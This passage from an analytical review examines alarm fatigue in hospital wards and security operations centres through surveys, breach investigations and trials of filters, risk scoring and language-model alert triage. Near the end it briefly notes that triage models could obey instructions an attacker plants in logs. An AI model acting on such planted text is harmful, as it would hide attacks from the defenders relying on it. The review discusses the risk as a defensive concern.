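A third survey, by the Ponemon Institute, covered 649 IT and security practitioners in North America, according to CIO Dive. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned the survey. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports an average of 4,330 alerts a day and says a team of seven investigated 37% of them.

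The last column of the table shows each average multiplied by the share of alerts the team handled. These figures are only a rough guide, because there may be no organization that matches the averages.

| Survey | Alerts a day | Share not handled | Implied number handled a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra, 2024 | 3,832 | 62% "ignored" | 1,460 |
| Vectra, 2026 | 2,992 | 63% "unaddressed" | 1,110 |
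| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | 4,330 | 63% not investigated | 1,600 |

Between Vectra's two surveys, alerts fell by 840 a day, but the share that teams handled hardly changed, and the number they handled fell by about a quarter. If teams ignored alerts only because they ran out of time, they should have handled a larger share. Many SOCs may investigate only alerts above a fixed severity, whatever the total, or respondents may not know the true share and give a round estimate. The surveys also had different respondents, so comparing them can't establish why teams ignore alerts.

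Respondents may also differ on whether an alert that AI software investigated and closed counts as addressed. In Vectra's 2026 survey, 76% of respondents said that AI agents or assistants handled more than a tenth of their workload.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by "investigated". If the seven people in the Crogl survey shared 1,600 alerts equally, each would investigate about 230 a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. The analysts in the exercise by Kersten and others took a median of 10 minutes per alert. The respondents must therefore have counted quick looks, grouped alerts or automated checks as investigations, or overestimated how many alerts they investigate.

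A company that sells automated investigation benefits from reporting a high number of uninvestigated alerts, and a broad definition of "ignored" will produce a high number. Sponsored figures can still be accurate. TechSpective warns readers about Crogl's interest but says the figures match what practitioners have described for years.

Some papers also cite surveys for figures that the published survey reports don't contain. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the AI company TandemTrace, cites the SANS 2025 SOC survey as finding that two thirds of SOC teams can't keep up with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The published report of that survey, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), contains neither figure. In it, 85% of respondents named endpoint alerts as the main trigger for a response, and a lack of skilled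 staff was the top challenge. The two figures may come from unpublished answers, but readers can't check what the question was.

The TandemTrace paper also calculates that an organization with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend 10 minutes on each alert. The arithmetic is correct for eight-hour shifts without breaks, but the calculation assumes that every alert needs its own investigation, even repeated alerts about an approved scanner.

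### When managers and analysts disagree

When a survey asks one person to describe a whole organization, the results depend on who answers. In the 2026 SANS survey, 59% of leaders said that management paid close attention to the SOC's needs in hiring and keeping staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. Crowley treats the two groups as describing the same organizations, but they answered separate surveys, so some of the gap may reflect differences between their employers.

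Kokulu and colleagues interviewed some managers and analysts from the same SOC. One analyst called the SOC's automated reports ambiguous and hard to interpret, while that analyst's manager thought the reporting was in perfect condition. Managers and analysts could easily disagree in the same way about ignored alerts. A manager may know the policy and the number of closed tickets, but only the analyst who closed an alert knows how carefully they read it.

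### Reported fatigue and recorded responses

Nurses' accounts are valuable for the same reason. Without the questionnaire in the Dutch newborn unit and the explanations from the nurses shadowed on the American ward, a researcher might have thought nurses were neglecting patients when they had carefully decided not to enter a room.

People may be less reliable when reporting how quickly they respond. The Dutch nurses' accounts of responding when parents were present conflicted with the Philadelphia recordings, although the two hospitals may differ.

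Alarm fatigue questionnaires typically combine a nurse's ratings of statements about, for example, irritation or trouble concentrating into a single score. The score can show how much alarms burden the nurse, and a hospital has good reason to reduce that burden even if nobody is responding more slowly. But a high score doesn't identify the nurses who ignore alarms, because a nurse who conscientiously answers every alarm may be more worn out than a colleague who has learned to ignore most of them.

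None of the studies described so far compared each person's reported fatigue with that person's recorded responses, so they don't show that reported fatigue predicts how people respond. The simulated ward experiment by Shanmugham and colleagues comes closest, but the adjusted monitor settings could have lowered the reported workload and raised the response rate independently. It therefore doesn't show that nurses who feel more burdened respond less than other nurses with the same monitor settings.

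To test this directly, researchers would have to give each nurse a questionnaire, then time the nurse's responses to similar alarms while accounting for the number and condition of the patients. The existing video studies would be too small to detect anything but a strong relationship. With 38 nurses, as in the larger Philadelphia study, a correlation below about 0.32 would not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

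A SOC could run the same test with less effort. Managers told Kokulu and colleagues that they already record when tickets open and close, how quickly staff react, and how many tickets each analyst handles. They could compare these records with analysts' answers about fatigue, provided analysts trusted managers not to use the answers against them.

Even then, the answers and tickets would not show how many attacks the analysts missed. In Vectra's 2024 survey, 71% of respondents said they worried every week about missing an attack buried among other alerts. This is good evidence that they worry, but they can't report attacks they never noticed. To estimate how many attacks its analysts miss, a SOC would have to plant simulated ones among its ordinary alerts and count how many they catch.

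## Deaths and security breaches that followed unanswered alarms

Video studies are too short to capture many missed emergencies, and surveys can't show how many occur. Incident reports trace a death or a breach back to the alarm that came before it.

### Hospital events reported to the Joint Commission

The standard official count comes from the Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), which lists 98 alarm-related events in the commission's database from January 2009 to June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some bodily function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. Ninety-four of the events happened in hospitals.

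Hospitals report most alarm-related events voluntarily. The Joint Commission warns that the reports cover only a small proportion of actual events and can't show how common these events are or whether they are increasing. Patients died in 82% of the reported events, but that share may be high only because hospitals are more likely to report an event when the patient dies.

The alert gives numbers for four contributing factors:

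| Factor | Events |
|---|---|
| Someone inappropriately turned the alarm off | 36 |
| The alarm system was absent or inadequate | 30 |
| Staff could not hear the alarm in all areas | 25 |
| The alarm settings were improper | 21 |

These figures add up to more than 98 because an event can have several causes. Alarm fatigue is not one of the causes listed. The Joint Commission calls it "the most common contributing factor" in a second list, which covers factors beyond those reported to the database. That list has no numbers, so the best-known official statement about alarm fatigue is not supported by a published count.

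Fatigue may still have contributed to some of the 36 cases, since the Joint Commission describes staff who turn alarms down or off because of constant noise. But a nurse may also silence an alarm during a procedure and forget to turn it back on. In other counted events, there may have been no alarm, or none that anyone could hear.

The alert also cites a US Food and Drug Administration database with reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, or about 100 a year. A press release, *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), gives the period as four years, which would mean about 140 deaths a year, but the alert's exact dates are more credible. The alert doesn't break these deaths down by cause. No official body appears to have published a comparable count since.

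### An hour of alarms in intensive care

The Joint Commission, drawing on a Boston Globe article, describes the death of a 60-year-old man who was in intensive care in the summer of 2010 with a head injury from a falling tree branch. His heart rate rose rapidly and his blood oxygen fell, and both changes set off alarms. Staff responded only after an hour, when a more critical alarm signaled that he had stopped breathing. By then, the lack of oxygen had caused irreversible brain damage. The hospital withdrew life support several days later.

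In its headline, the Globe called alarm fatigue a factor in the death, while the Joint Commission blamed a "system failure". The Commission's short account omits where the nurses were, how many patients they had, whether they heard the first alarms, and how often the monitor had been wrong. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the cause was distrust of the alarms, a shortage of staff, or an alarm that was too quiet.

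Staff responded to the most urgent alarm but not to the earlier, less urgent ones, which suggests they may have been prioritizing by urgency. In the larger Philadelphia video study, nurses also answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms much faster than other alarms. Prioritizing this way is usually sensible, but it fails when the less urgent alarm is the only one that comes early enough to help.

### Four breaches with recorded alarms

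Security breaches leave better records, because software logs the time of each alert and of many of the attacker's actions. In each of these four cases, a tool detected the attack well before anyone effectively responded:

| Organization | First alarm | End of the delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, an American retailer | About November 28, 2013 | The Justice Department contacted Target on December 12 | About 2 weeks |
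| Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health services | March 31, 2021 | The attacker disabled its computers on May 14 | 44 days |
| 3CX, a maker of phone software | March 22, 2023 | An outside security firm identified the attack on March 29 | 7 days |
| Capita, a British outsourcing company | March 22, 2023, 8:00 a.m. | Its SOC isolated the infected laptop on March 24 at 6:07 p.m. | 58 hours |

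#### Target

The main public reconstruction of the Target breach is the US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its forensic investigation.

The attackers reportedly got into Target's network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Antivirus software flagged a company server around November 28. By November 30, the attackers had infected most of Target's payment terminals with software that copied card data. That day they installed more software to move the stolen data out of the network, and a FireEye detection system sent Target's security staff urgent alerts about the server that the antivirus software had flagged. It sent more alerts around December 2, the day the data began to leave. The security team did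 not react. The attackers took details of 40 million payment cards and up to 70 million other customer records.

According to a press report quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014), Target's investigators found the FireEye alerts only when they went back through the logs after the Justice Department's call.

The alert had the generic name "malware.binary". The Senate staff suggest that the security team might have taken it for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming." This is plausible, but they give no figures on earlier false alarms and no evidence that anyone reasoned this way. The AI Incident Database still lists the breach as one in which staff ignored alerts, reportedly because they came among many other potentially false ones. The vague name could also have been a problem in itself, because it gave no reason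 for the alarm.

#### Ireland's Health Service Executive

The records from Ireland are much fuller. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review for the board of the Health Service Executive (HSE), drew on more than 2,500 records and 81 interviews. The attack began on March 18, 2021, when an employee opened an infected spreadsheet. It ended with ransomware, which encrypts an organization's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them.

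| Date | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | Antivirus software detects two common attack tools on the first infected computer | Nobody investigates, and the software is set to monitor rather than block |
| May 7 | The software detects one of the tools on six servers | The HSE does not notice until May 12 |
| May 10 | A hospital finds the same tool on two of its systems and asks its security supplier for advice | The supplier calls the risk low because it believes the antivirus software has removed the threat |
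| May 12 | The HSE's own supplier emails about alerts on two servers | The HSE scans the servers the same day |
| May 12 | A second hospital reports suspicious activity coming from the HSE | The HSE investigates and wrongly concludes that the threat comes from the hospital |
| May 13 | The supplier reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems since May 7 | The security team asks colleagues to restart the servers |

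The attacker launched the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on May 14. HSE managers estimated that it encrypted 80% of the computer systems, and recovery took more than four months.

PwC attributes the missed alerts to a lack of expertise and the absence of a process for handling such incidents. The HSE had about 15 full-time-equivalent security staff, including two students, for more than 70,000 devices. Most had a background in general IT. No single manager was responsible for cybersecurity, and nobody monitored the antivirus software around the clock.

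None of these findings involves distrust caused by earlier false alarms. But any evidence of such distrust may be gone, because the attack also encrypted the server that collected the antivirus alerts. PwC reports that the HSE could no longer determine which detections had reached that server.

Two other organizations acted on their alerts. One was the second hospital, which the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) identifies as Beaumont Hospital. It hired incident specialists, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. The Department of Health called in the national cybersecurity agency and quickly installed better detection software. The hospital escaped the ransomware, and the department blocked it on the vast majority of its systems. PwC concludes that the HSE would probably have prevented widespread encryption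 if it had responded the same way.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to having a comparison group, since the same attacker struck all three organizations in the same week. The comparison is imperfect because the hospital and the department had smaller networks to protect, and the hospital already had a useful security tool in place. Acting quickly also did not prevent all harm, since the attacker had opened files on the hospital's systems before staff stopped the attack.

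#### 3CX

In the 3CX case, the people responsible cited their experience of false alarms as a reason for not acting. Attackers had hidden malicious code in 3CX's desktop phone application, so customers infected themselves by installing a genuine update. On March 22, 2023, the security company SentinelOne saw a surge in detections of the application (Splunk, *3CX Supply Chain Attack*). Customers began asking about the alerts on 3CX's support forum the same day (Techdirt, *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*, 2023). 3CX's support team knew of the detections and did nothing for a week, according to an Ars Technica report relayed by Dissent (*3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action*, 2023). Another security firm, CrowdStrike, identified the malicious activity on March 29.

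The chief executive, Nick Galea, denied ignoring the alerts. In comments republished in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said the company had checked the application on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs. The scan found nothing wrong, so 3CX treated the alert as a false positive, which Galea called "not unusual for VoIP apps" (internet calling apps). A second check a few days later gave the same result.

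3CX therefore cross-checked the alarm, but with a weak test. SentinelOne's software had reacted to what the application did, whereas a file scan mainly shows whether a file resembles known malware. Suppose such a scan clears 99% of harmless applications and 90% of newly tampered ones. A clear result then reduces the odds of an attack by only 9%, and repeating the same scan adds very little.

Fortinet, another security company, reports that many organizations also took the detections for false positives and exempted the application in their security software. Like muting a rule, this can silence later alerts as well. The damage was limited, however. Splunk mentions attackers taking direct control of machines in only a small number of cases.

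#### Capita

In October 2025, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Capita £14 million after attackers stole data on 6.7 million people. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives a timeline of the attack, accurate to the minute.

A Capita employee's laptop downloaded a malicious file at 7:52 a.m. on March 22, 2023. Eight minutes later, detection software raised an alert with the second-highest priority and created a task for the company's SOC. At about 8:50, the SOC received an automatic reminder that it had missed its one-hour target for responding. At 12:21 p.m., the attacker logged in with an administrator account that gave wide control of the network. The next day, at 1:06 p.m., the software detected the theft of passwords from the laptop. The SOC isolated the laptop 29 hours after that, but by then the attacker had other ways in. The attacker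 began stealing data on March 29 and deployed ransomware on March 31.

Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. From November 2022 to March 2023, it responded that quickly to between 19% and 29% of them each month. Often only one analyst worked each shift, while the ICO considers three typical for a company of Capita's size.

Capita told the ICO that it had been dealing with far more alerts than usual. High-priority alerts in March were double the average for the previous six months. But the SOC had missed its target even more often in December and January, when there were fewer alerts, so the increase can't be the main explanation. The ICO points to long-standing problems that may have included too few staff, too little training and inefficient procedures.

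The ICO doesn't mention distrust of the alerts in explaining the delay, and the published notice leaves out the daily numbers of alerts. The ICO's account contains no evidence that analysts had come to assume most high-priority alerts were harmless, though they may well have, since they could answer only a quarter of them on time.

### Defenses that waited for a person

At Target, the HSE and Capita, software detected the attack, but a person had to stop it. Target's FireEye system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but the company had not allowed it to. The HSE's antivirus software monitored its servers but did not block threats. Capita's SOC had no way to isolate a laptop automatically. ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports that some automated action was immediate, and Capita said that its software had stopped the suspicious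 process. But the process had already run long enough to download the attacker's tools.

The ICO concludes that Capita would probably have confined the attack to one device if it had responded within four hours. Even a four-hour response may be slow by current standards. The ICO's notice cites a CrowdStrike estimate that attackers take an average of one hour and 58 minutes to move from the first machine to another.

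The 3CX attack also shows why organizations hesitate to let software act alone. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026), which promotes the company's own product, describes how that product automatically blocked the 3CX application days before anyone announced an attack. One customer complained, "You demolished my call center," because staff could not make or receive customer calls for a day. The block turned out to be justified, but a false alarm would have caused the same disruption.

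### Alarms that nobody investigated afterward

Investigators start after a disaster, when they already know which alert mattered, but the analyst at the time saw that alert among many others. An alert that belonged to a successful attack would look like an obvious warning in a report on the attack, yet at the supercomputing center about 13,000 other alerts arrived for each such alert.

Incident reports also leave out the alarms that people were right to ignore. If 3CX had dismissed similar alerts many times before, as Galea's remark suggests, it may have been right every time, with no incident to report. Because these cases cover only ignored alarms that ended in harm, they can't establish whether ignoring alarms is dangerous. That would require comparing how often harm followed ignored alarms with how often it followed answered ones.

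The hospital figures also can't show the risk of ignoring an alarm, because the total number of ignored alarms is unknown. They show only that harm followed a tiny fraction of the country's alarms, even if the true number of events was 100 times higher than the Joint Commission's 98. At the rate Drew and colleagues recorded, the five intensive care units in San Francisco alone would have had about 16 million audible alarms in the 42 months covered by those 98 events.

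The purpose of an investigation also affects which causes investigators find. The ICO had to decide whether Capita had met its legal duty to protect data, and staffing levels and response targets are good evidence on that question. An analyst's doubts about an alert are harder to document, because people seldom write down why they did not open it. The Capita and HSE findings do not include distrust, but this is only weak evidence that it played no part.

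The cases show that a correct alarm can go unanswered for hours or weeks while an attacker does serious damage, even with no recorded loss of trust in the alarms. They also show that answering an alarm is not always enough to stop an attack. The HSE scanned its servers on the day its supplier asked, and 3CX checked its application twice. Both would appear as answered alarms in a log of response times.

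## Trials of reducing false alarms

Hospitals and SOCs cut false alarms in the hope that staff will answer the remaining alarms faster and miss fewer real dangers. Most trials measure only the number of alarms. A drop in that number is weak evidence of benefit, because switching off every monitor would reduce it to zero.

### Wider limits and short delays

The simplest changes are to a monitor's default settings. Lowering the limit for low oxygen from 90% to 88% removes alarms for readings between the two. Lengthening the delay before an alarm sounds removes alarms for readings that recover quickly. If a patient's oxygen falls below the limit for 12 seconds, a monitor with a 5-second delay sounds an alarm, but one with a 15-second delay does not. If the oxygen stays low for three minutes, the longer delay makes the alarm only 10 seconds later.

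Delaying alarms can prevent many of them because many are brief. In the Dutch newborn unit that Joshi and colleagues studied, the median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, so waiting another 10 seconds before sounding each one would have prevented about half of them.

*Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) tested changes to alarm settings and electrode care with 429 patients in two neuroscience intensive care units in San Francisco. One unit, chosen at random, lowered its oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the alarm delay from 5 to 15 seconds. Its nurses also prepared patients' skin and changed their electrodes in a new way. The other unit carried on as usual. The table shows the average number of alarms per patient per hour before and during the month of the trial.

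| Alarms | Changed unit | Comparison unit |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 0.85 → 0.30 | 0.81 → 0.90 |
| Failed heart-monitor lead | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| Signal noise, shown on screen only | 11.64 → 8.48 | 13.40 → 9.41 |
| Six critical heart-rhythm alarms | 0.070 → 0.083 | 0.070 → 0.033 |
| All audible alarms | 6.73 → 6.25 | 6.71 → 7.07 |
| All alarms, audible and silent | 40.77 → 28.23 | 38.43 → 38.29 |

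Low-oxygen alarms fell by 65% in the changed unit. This is the only row in which the difference between the two units' changes was statistically significant. Because low-oxygen alarms made up at most an eighth of audible alarms, a nurse with two patients would still have heard about 12 or 13 alarms an hour, hardly fewer than before.

Mammone found no sign that the new settings harmed patients. The unit had four cardiopulmonary arrests and two cases of acute respiratory compromise in the six months before the change, and two arrests and one case of respiratory compromise in the six months after. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate increase in risk, and Mammone did not measure how nurses responded to alarms. Each group had only one unit, so other changes in either unit could also have affected the results, but the new settings are by far the most likely reason for such a large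 fall in low-oxygen alarms.

### New electrodes and skin preparation

A heart monitor picks up small voltages through the skin, and poor contact can create noise that the software misclassifies as an abnormal rhythm. Nurses in the unit where Mammone tested changes therefore rubbed the skin with mildly abrasive paper and applied fresh wet-gel electrodes every day. They followed this routine 85% of the time, according to daily checks.

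The change had no detectable effect on alarms for failed leads, signal noise or critical heart rhythms. The average share of critical rhythm alarms that were false went from 84% to 86% in the changed unit and from 87% to 77% in the comparison unit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate of all heart-rhythm alarms, many of them silent, fell from 14.1 to 5.4 an hour in the changed unit and rose in the comparison unit. But this result was only just statistically significant, and the rate varied greatly between patients.

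Noise alarms fell by 27% in the intervention unit, but they also fell by 30% in the comparison unit. Without that comparison, the electrodes would have looked successful. An earlier, non-randomized study by Cvach and others reported much better results. Total alarms in its two units fell by 44% and 47% after nurses began changing electrodes daily, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021). Electrodes may have been a bigger problem in those units. In San Francisco, Drew and colleagues had found a poor signal in only 9% of false rhythm alarms, so better electrode contact could have prevented few of them.

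### Limits for each patient and daily reviews

Staff can also set alarm limits for each patient, so that someone whose heart normally beats fast doesn't set off alarms all day. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Clemenson and Tellson that adjusted heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15%. Non-actionable alarms fell by 43%, with no reported loss of safety, but the study was not randomized.

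*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that most Israeli hospitals have allowed only physicians to change alarm limits, partly because physicians have resisted giving nurses that authority. A nurse who notices an unsuitable limit at night may have to put up with the alarms until a physician is free.

*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, a randomized trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, used daily safety meetings to draw attention to the monitors that needed it. Eight units already held these short meetings, or huddles. The researchers paired similar units and tossed a coin to decide which one in each pair would also discuss alarms. On weekdays, they gave the nurse leading the meeting a sheet showing the types of alarm and current settings for up to four patients whose monitors had recently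 given the most high-priority alarms.

The teams held 580 such discussions and agreed on a change in 62% of them. Staff made nearly all the agreed changes. The most common was to stop monitoring the child altogether (32%), followed by monitoring only when the child was asleep or unsupervised (24%). Others included widening the heart-rate limits (13%) and lengthening the delay before oxygen alarms sounded (5%).

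Children whose alarms the teams discussed had 135 fewer alarms in the next 24 hours than in the previous 24. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because the researchers picked children whose monitors were unusually noisy that morning. Similar children whom no team discussed had 38 fewer alarms. The estimated benefit is therefore 97 fewer alarms a day, but the trial did not randomize which children the teams discussed, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

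In the randomized comparison between whole units, the meetings had no detectable effect, and alarm rates rose slightly in both groups. The researchers attribute this to the small number of children reached, an average of 0.85 per unit per day. They calculate that on a unit with 20 patients and 1,200 alarms a day, the meetings would remove about 61 alarms, or 5%, and that newly admitted patients whose monitors alarm often could easily offset that reduction.

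Non-randomized studies cited in the same paper reported larger reductions. In one adult intensive care unit, alarms fell from 168 to 84 per patient per day after a nightly alarm round was introduced. Elsewhere, they fell from 180 to 40 after a package of changes. Those programs may have reached more patients, or other changes may have contributed to the reductions.

None of the children discussed in Philadelphia had a cardiac or respiratory arrest that led to an emergency call. Staff called the hospital's rapid response team for them 26 times, and the researchers judged from the records that none of these calls resulted from the alarm changes. They recommend that hospitals first change default settings and delays, which affect every patient, and then use meetings for the monitors that still alarm too often.

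### Effects on nurses' responses

Neither randomized trial measured whether nurses responded better once they had fewer alarms. Yousefinya and colleagues did observe nurses' responses in an intensive care unit at a large hospital in southern Iran. They watched the unit's 60 nurses for 100 hours, trained them with a new manual in six four-hour sessions, and then watched them for another 100 hours. The manual covered electrodes, alarm limits and delays, ventilators, and pumps.

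| In 100 hours of observation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| True alarms, including a few technical ones | 142 | 267 |
| Alarms with an effective response | 270 (38.9%) | 245 (46.9%) |
| Alarms that a nurse answered | 299 (43.1%) | 324 (62.1%) |

The share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. This increase was statistically significant overall, but not for any single type of equipment. The number of effective responses fell, but the number of alarms fell by a larger proportion.

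This could have happened without any change in the nurses' behavior. False alarms made up a much smaller share afterward, so the overall rates would have been almost exactly those in the table if nurses had responded effectively to 60% of true alarms and a third of false ones in both periods. Nurses also answered more alarms in total, which is better evidence that they changed their habits. But there was no comparison group, and the near doubling of true alarms suggests that the patients or their monitoring also changed. The study did not count missed emergencies.

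The simulated-ward study by Shanmugham and colleagues raises a similar problem. On the default settings, participants addressed an average of about 12 of the 18 alarms. Only eight alarms needed action, and the researchers don't report those separately, so participants may have addressed every alarm that mattered. Of the alarms they addressed, participants handled 9.5% incorrectly on the default settings and 2.6% on the adjusted ones, which is more direct evidence of better care.

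Software could remove many false alarms without nurses having to change anything. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a 2022 review of 69 publications, reports strong evidence that such systems can reduce alarm fatigue. Tree-based models, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, were the most common statistical method. But most of the publications were about avoiding technically false alarms, and a program's ability to recognize a slipped sensor does not show that nurses respond faster once it is installed. Such a program would also leave alarms that are valid but require no action, and the reviewers call for more work on those.

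Studies of alarm fatigue itself are even harder to compare because the term has no agreed definition, as Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*.

### Exclusions that stay in detection rules

A SOC can reduce false alarms from a detection rule by adding an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a particular circumstance. For example, one widely shared rule flags programs that read the part of Windows memory where login credentials are kept. In 2021, one of its maintainers excluded a legitimate Windows program because it kept triggering the rule.

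Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked such exclusions through nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules used by many commercial and open-source tools. A program compared successive versions of each rule and flagged changes that made the rule ignore more without detecting more. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 83% of the flagged changes fit that description, and the program had found an estimated 91% of all such changes.

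Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran plausibly suggest that exclusions persist because people usually review a rule after it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt a review.

An old exclusion may still be needed if the harmless program that caused the alerts is still in use. The danger depends on how easily an attacker can meet the exclusion's conditions. If a rule ignores any program called "updater.exe", an attacker can give malware that name. Exploiting a rule that ignores only a program in a protected Windows folder first requires permission to write there. Of the file names and locations in the exclusions, 64% were of a kind that an attacker without special privileges could imitate, and 33% required access to a protected folder.

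Maintainers were no quicker to remove exclusions from a rule when it was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique. Of 71 such exclusions, 63 were still in force. With so few cases, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but it found no sign that maintainers pay special attention to the exclusions that leave the largest gaps. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting a review with exclusions that are both broad and easy to imitate, which make up about 12% of those based on file locations.

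The study has no data on missed attacks or on alerts removed. It also covers a shared collection of rules rather than a SOC's private rules, and SOC staff may review exclusions more or less often. However, an exclusion in a shared collection can do wider damage because it also creates a blind spot for organizations that have never used the harmless program.

### Adding up weak signals

Risk-based alerting keeps weak signals but doesn't show each one to an analyst. The system scores every alert and adds up the scores for each user or machine. An analyst reviews the alerts only when the total passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day may mean that malware is stealing files.

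Companies that use risk-based alerting report large gains. In one case, the share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33%. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) carried out the first systematic evaluation of the method in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*. They ranked alerts by risk instead of applying a single threshold, so that a SOC could work down the list as time allowed. They tested the ranking on eight sets of alerts from five computer environments.

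The most useful sign of an attack was several different rules raising alerts about the same machine within an hour. A burst of alerts within a minute also helped. On average, rare alerts were no more likely to be true than common ones. The best ranking combined five such signs, with weights chosen using the other datasets. It placed a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for a ranking by severity alone.

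The table shows the two datasets with the smallest shares of true alerts. Its figures apply if analysts review only the top tenth of the list.

| Dataset | All alerts | True alerts | True alerts in top tenth, by risk | True alerts in top tenth, by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated small company, network alerts | 9,186 | 44 | 43 | 29 |
| Simulated larger company, Windows alerts | 1,819 | 51 | 50 | 8 |

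In each dataset, analysts would skip 90% of the alerts and miss one true alert. The share of reviewed alerts that are true would rise from 0.5% to about 5% in the first dataset and from 3% to about 27% in the second. Analysts could still catch the attack behind a missed alert, because the other alerts from that attack would be near the top of the list.

The best ranking has a half-hour delay because it also uses later alerts to judge whether an alert is part of a pattern. If it uses only earlier alerts, its average score falls from 92% to 75%, barely better than ranking by severity. The delay matters because some attackers reach a second machine within two hours. An attacker who knows about the scoring could also spread the steps of an attack over several days, although a single step often triggers several rules at once.

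Only one of the eight datasets records activity at a real company, and the attack in it was simulated. Uetz and colleagues did not test the ranking with analysts. They point out that analysts who distrust it may keep checking low-ranked alerts, which would reduce the savings.

### Triage by trained filters and language models

Other filters learn from analysts' past decisions. Ndichu and colleagues describe one called DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. In its developers' tests, it cut analysts' workload by about 90%. Another filter, tested on alerts from a working SOC, identified 99.6% of the most critical ones. Ndichu and colleagues say that filters in use typically must miss less than 2% of real threats. They also warn that researchers seldom test whether attackers could disguise their activity to get past a filter.

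Language models can also investigate alerts. For *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a system in which a model reads an alert, chooses searches to run on the logs, summarizes the results, and gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. They tested four small models on two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one from an attack and one from ordinary activity. Each model judged each set 100 times.

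| Model | Attack: called malicious | Attack: called benign | No attack: called benign | No attack: called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 14% |

The models wrongly dismissed the attack in at most 4% of runs. GPT-5-mini never dismissed it, but it never cleared the harmless activity either, so it would have saved an analyst no work on false alarms. A filter's error rate is therefore of little use without the share of false alarms it removes. When the models could not search the logs and saw only the alert and a short overview, none of them ever recognized the attack, and Gemma called it benign every time.

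Repeating one case 100 times shows how consistent a model is, but not how many different attacks it would miss. The attack was also easy to detect, with 286 failed logins to a single account. However, these models are now far behind the best available. AIDA, the newer system described in the section on experiments with security alerts, missed about 3% of attacks in a much more varied set.

Unlike ordinary filters, language models could also follow instructions that an attacker has written into the logs, for example in a web address or user name. Eilertsen and colleagues list this among the problems that developers need to solve before relying on such a system.

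### When losing some true alarms is a good trade

A hypothetical SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are true. A filter removes 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones.

| | Before | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 | 891 |
| Share that are true | 1% | 8.8% | 0.06% |

Suppose first that the analysts have time for 300 alerts a day and choose them at random. They see an average of three true alerts a day without the filter and 9.5 with it, because they can then check every alert that remains. The filter is clearly worth using in this case, even though it removes one true alert every two days. The gain is smaller if the analysts already have a good way of choosing which alerts to check.

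If the analysts would otherwise check all 1,000 alerts carefully, the filter can only reduce the number of attacks they find, but it saves about 891 checks a day, or 30 hours of work at two minutes each. By the rule for when a check is worthwhile, the filter is worth using only if missing a true alert does less harm than having to make about 1,800 checks. That may be true for a blocked scan, but probably not for the first sign of ransomware.

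A filter that keeps 95% of true alerts will help analysts catch more of them if they were catching fewer than 95% before and now catch every one that remains. Many SOCs probably fall well short of 95%. Capita's, for example, was answering most of its high-priority alerts late before its data breach. A filter would not have solved this problem if analysts had still been slow to respond to the shorter list.

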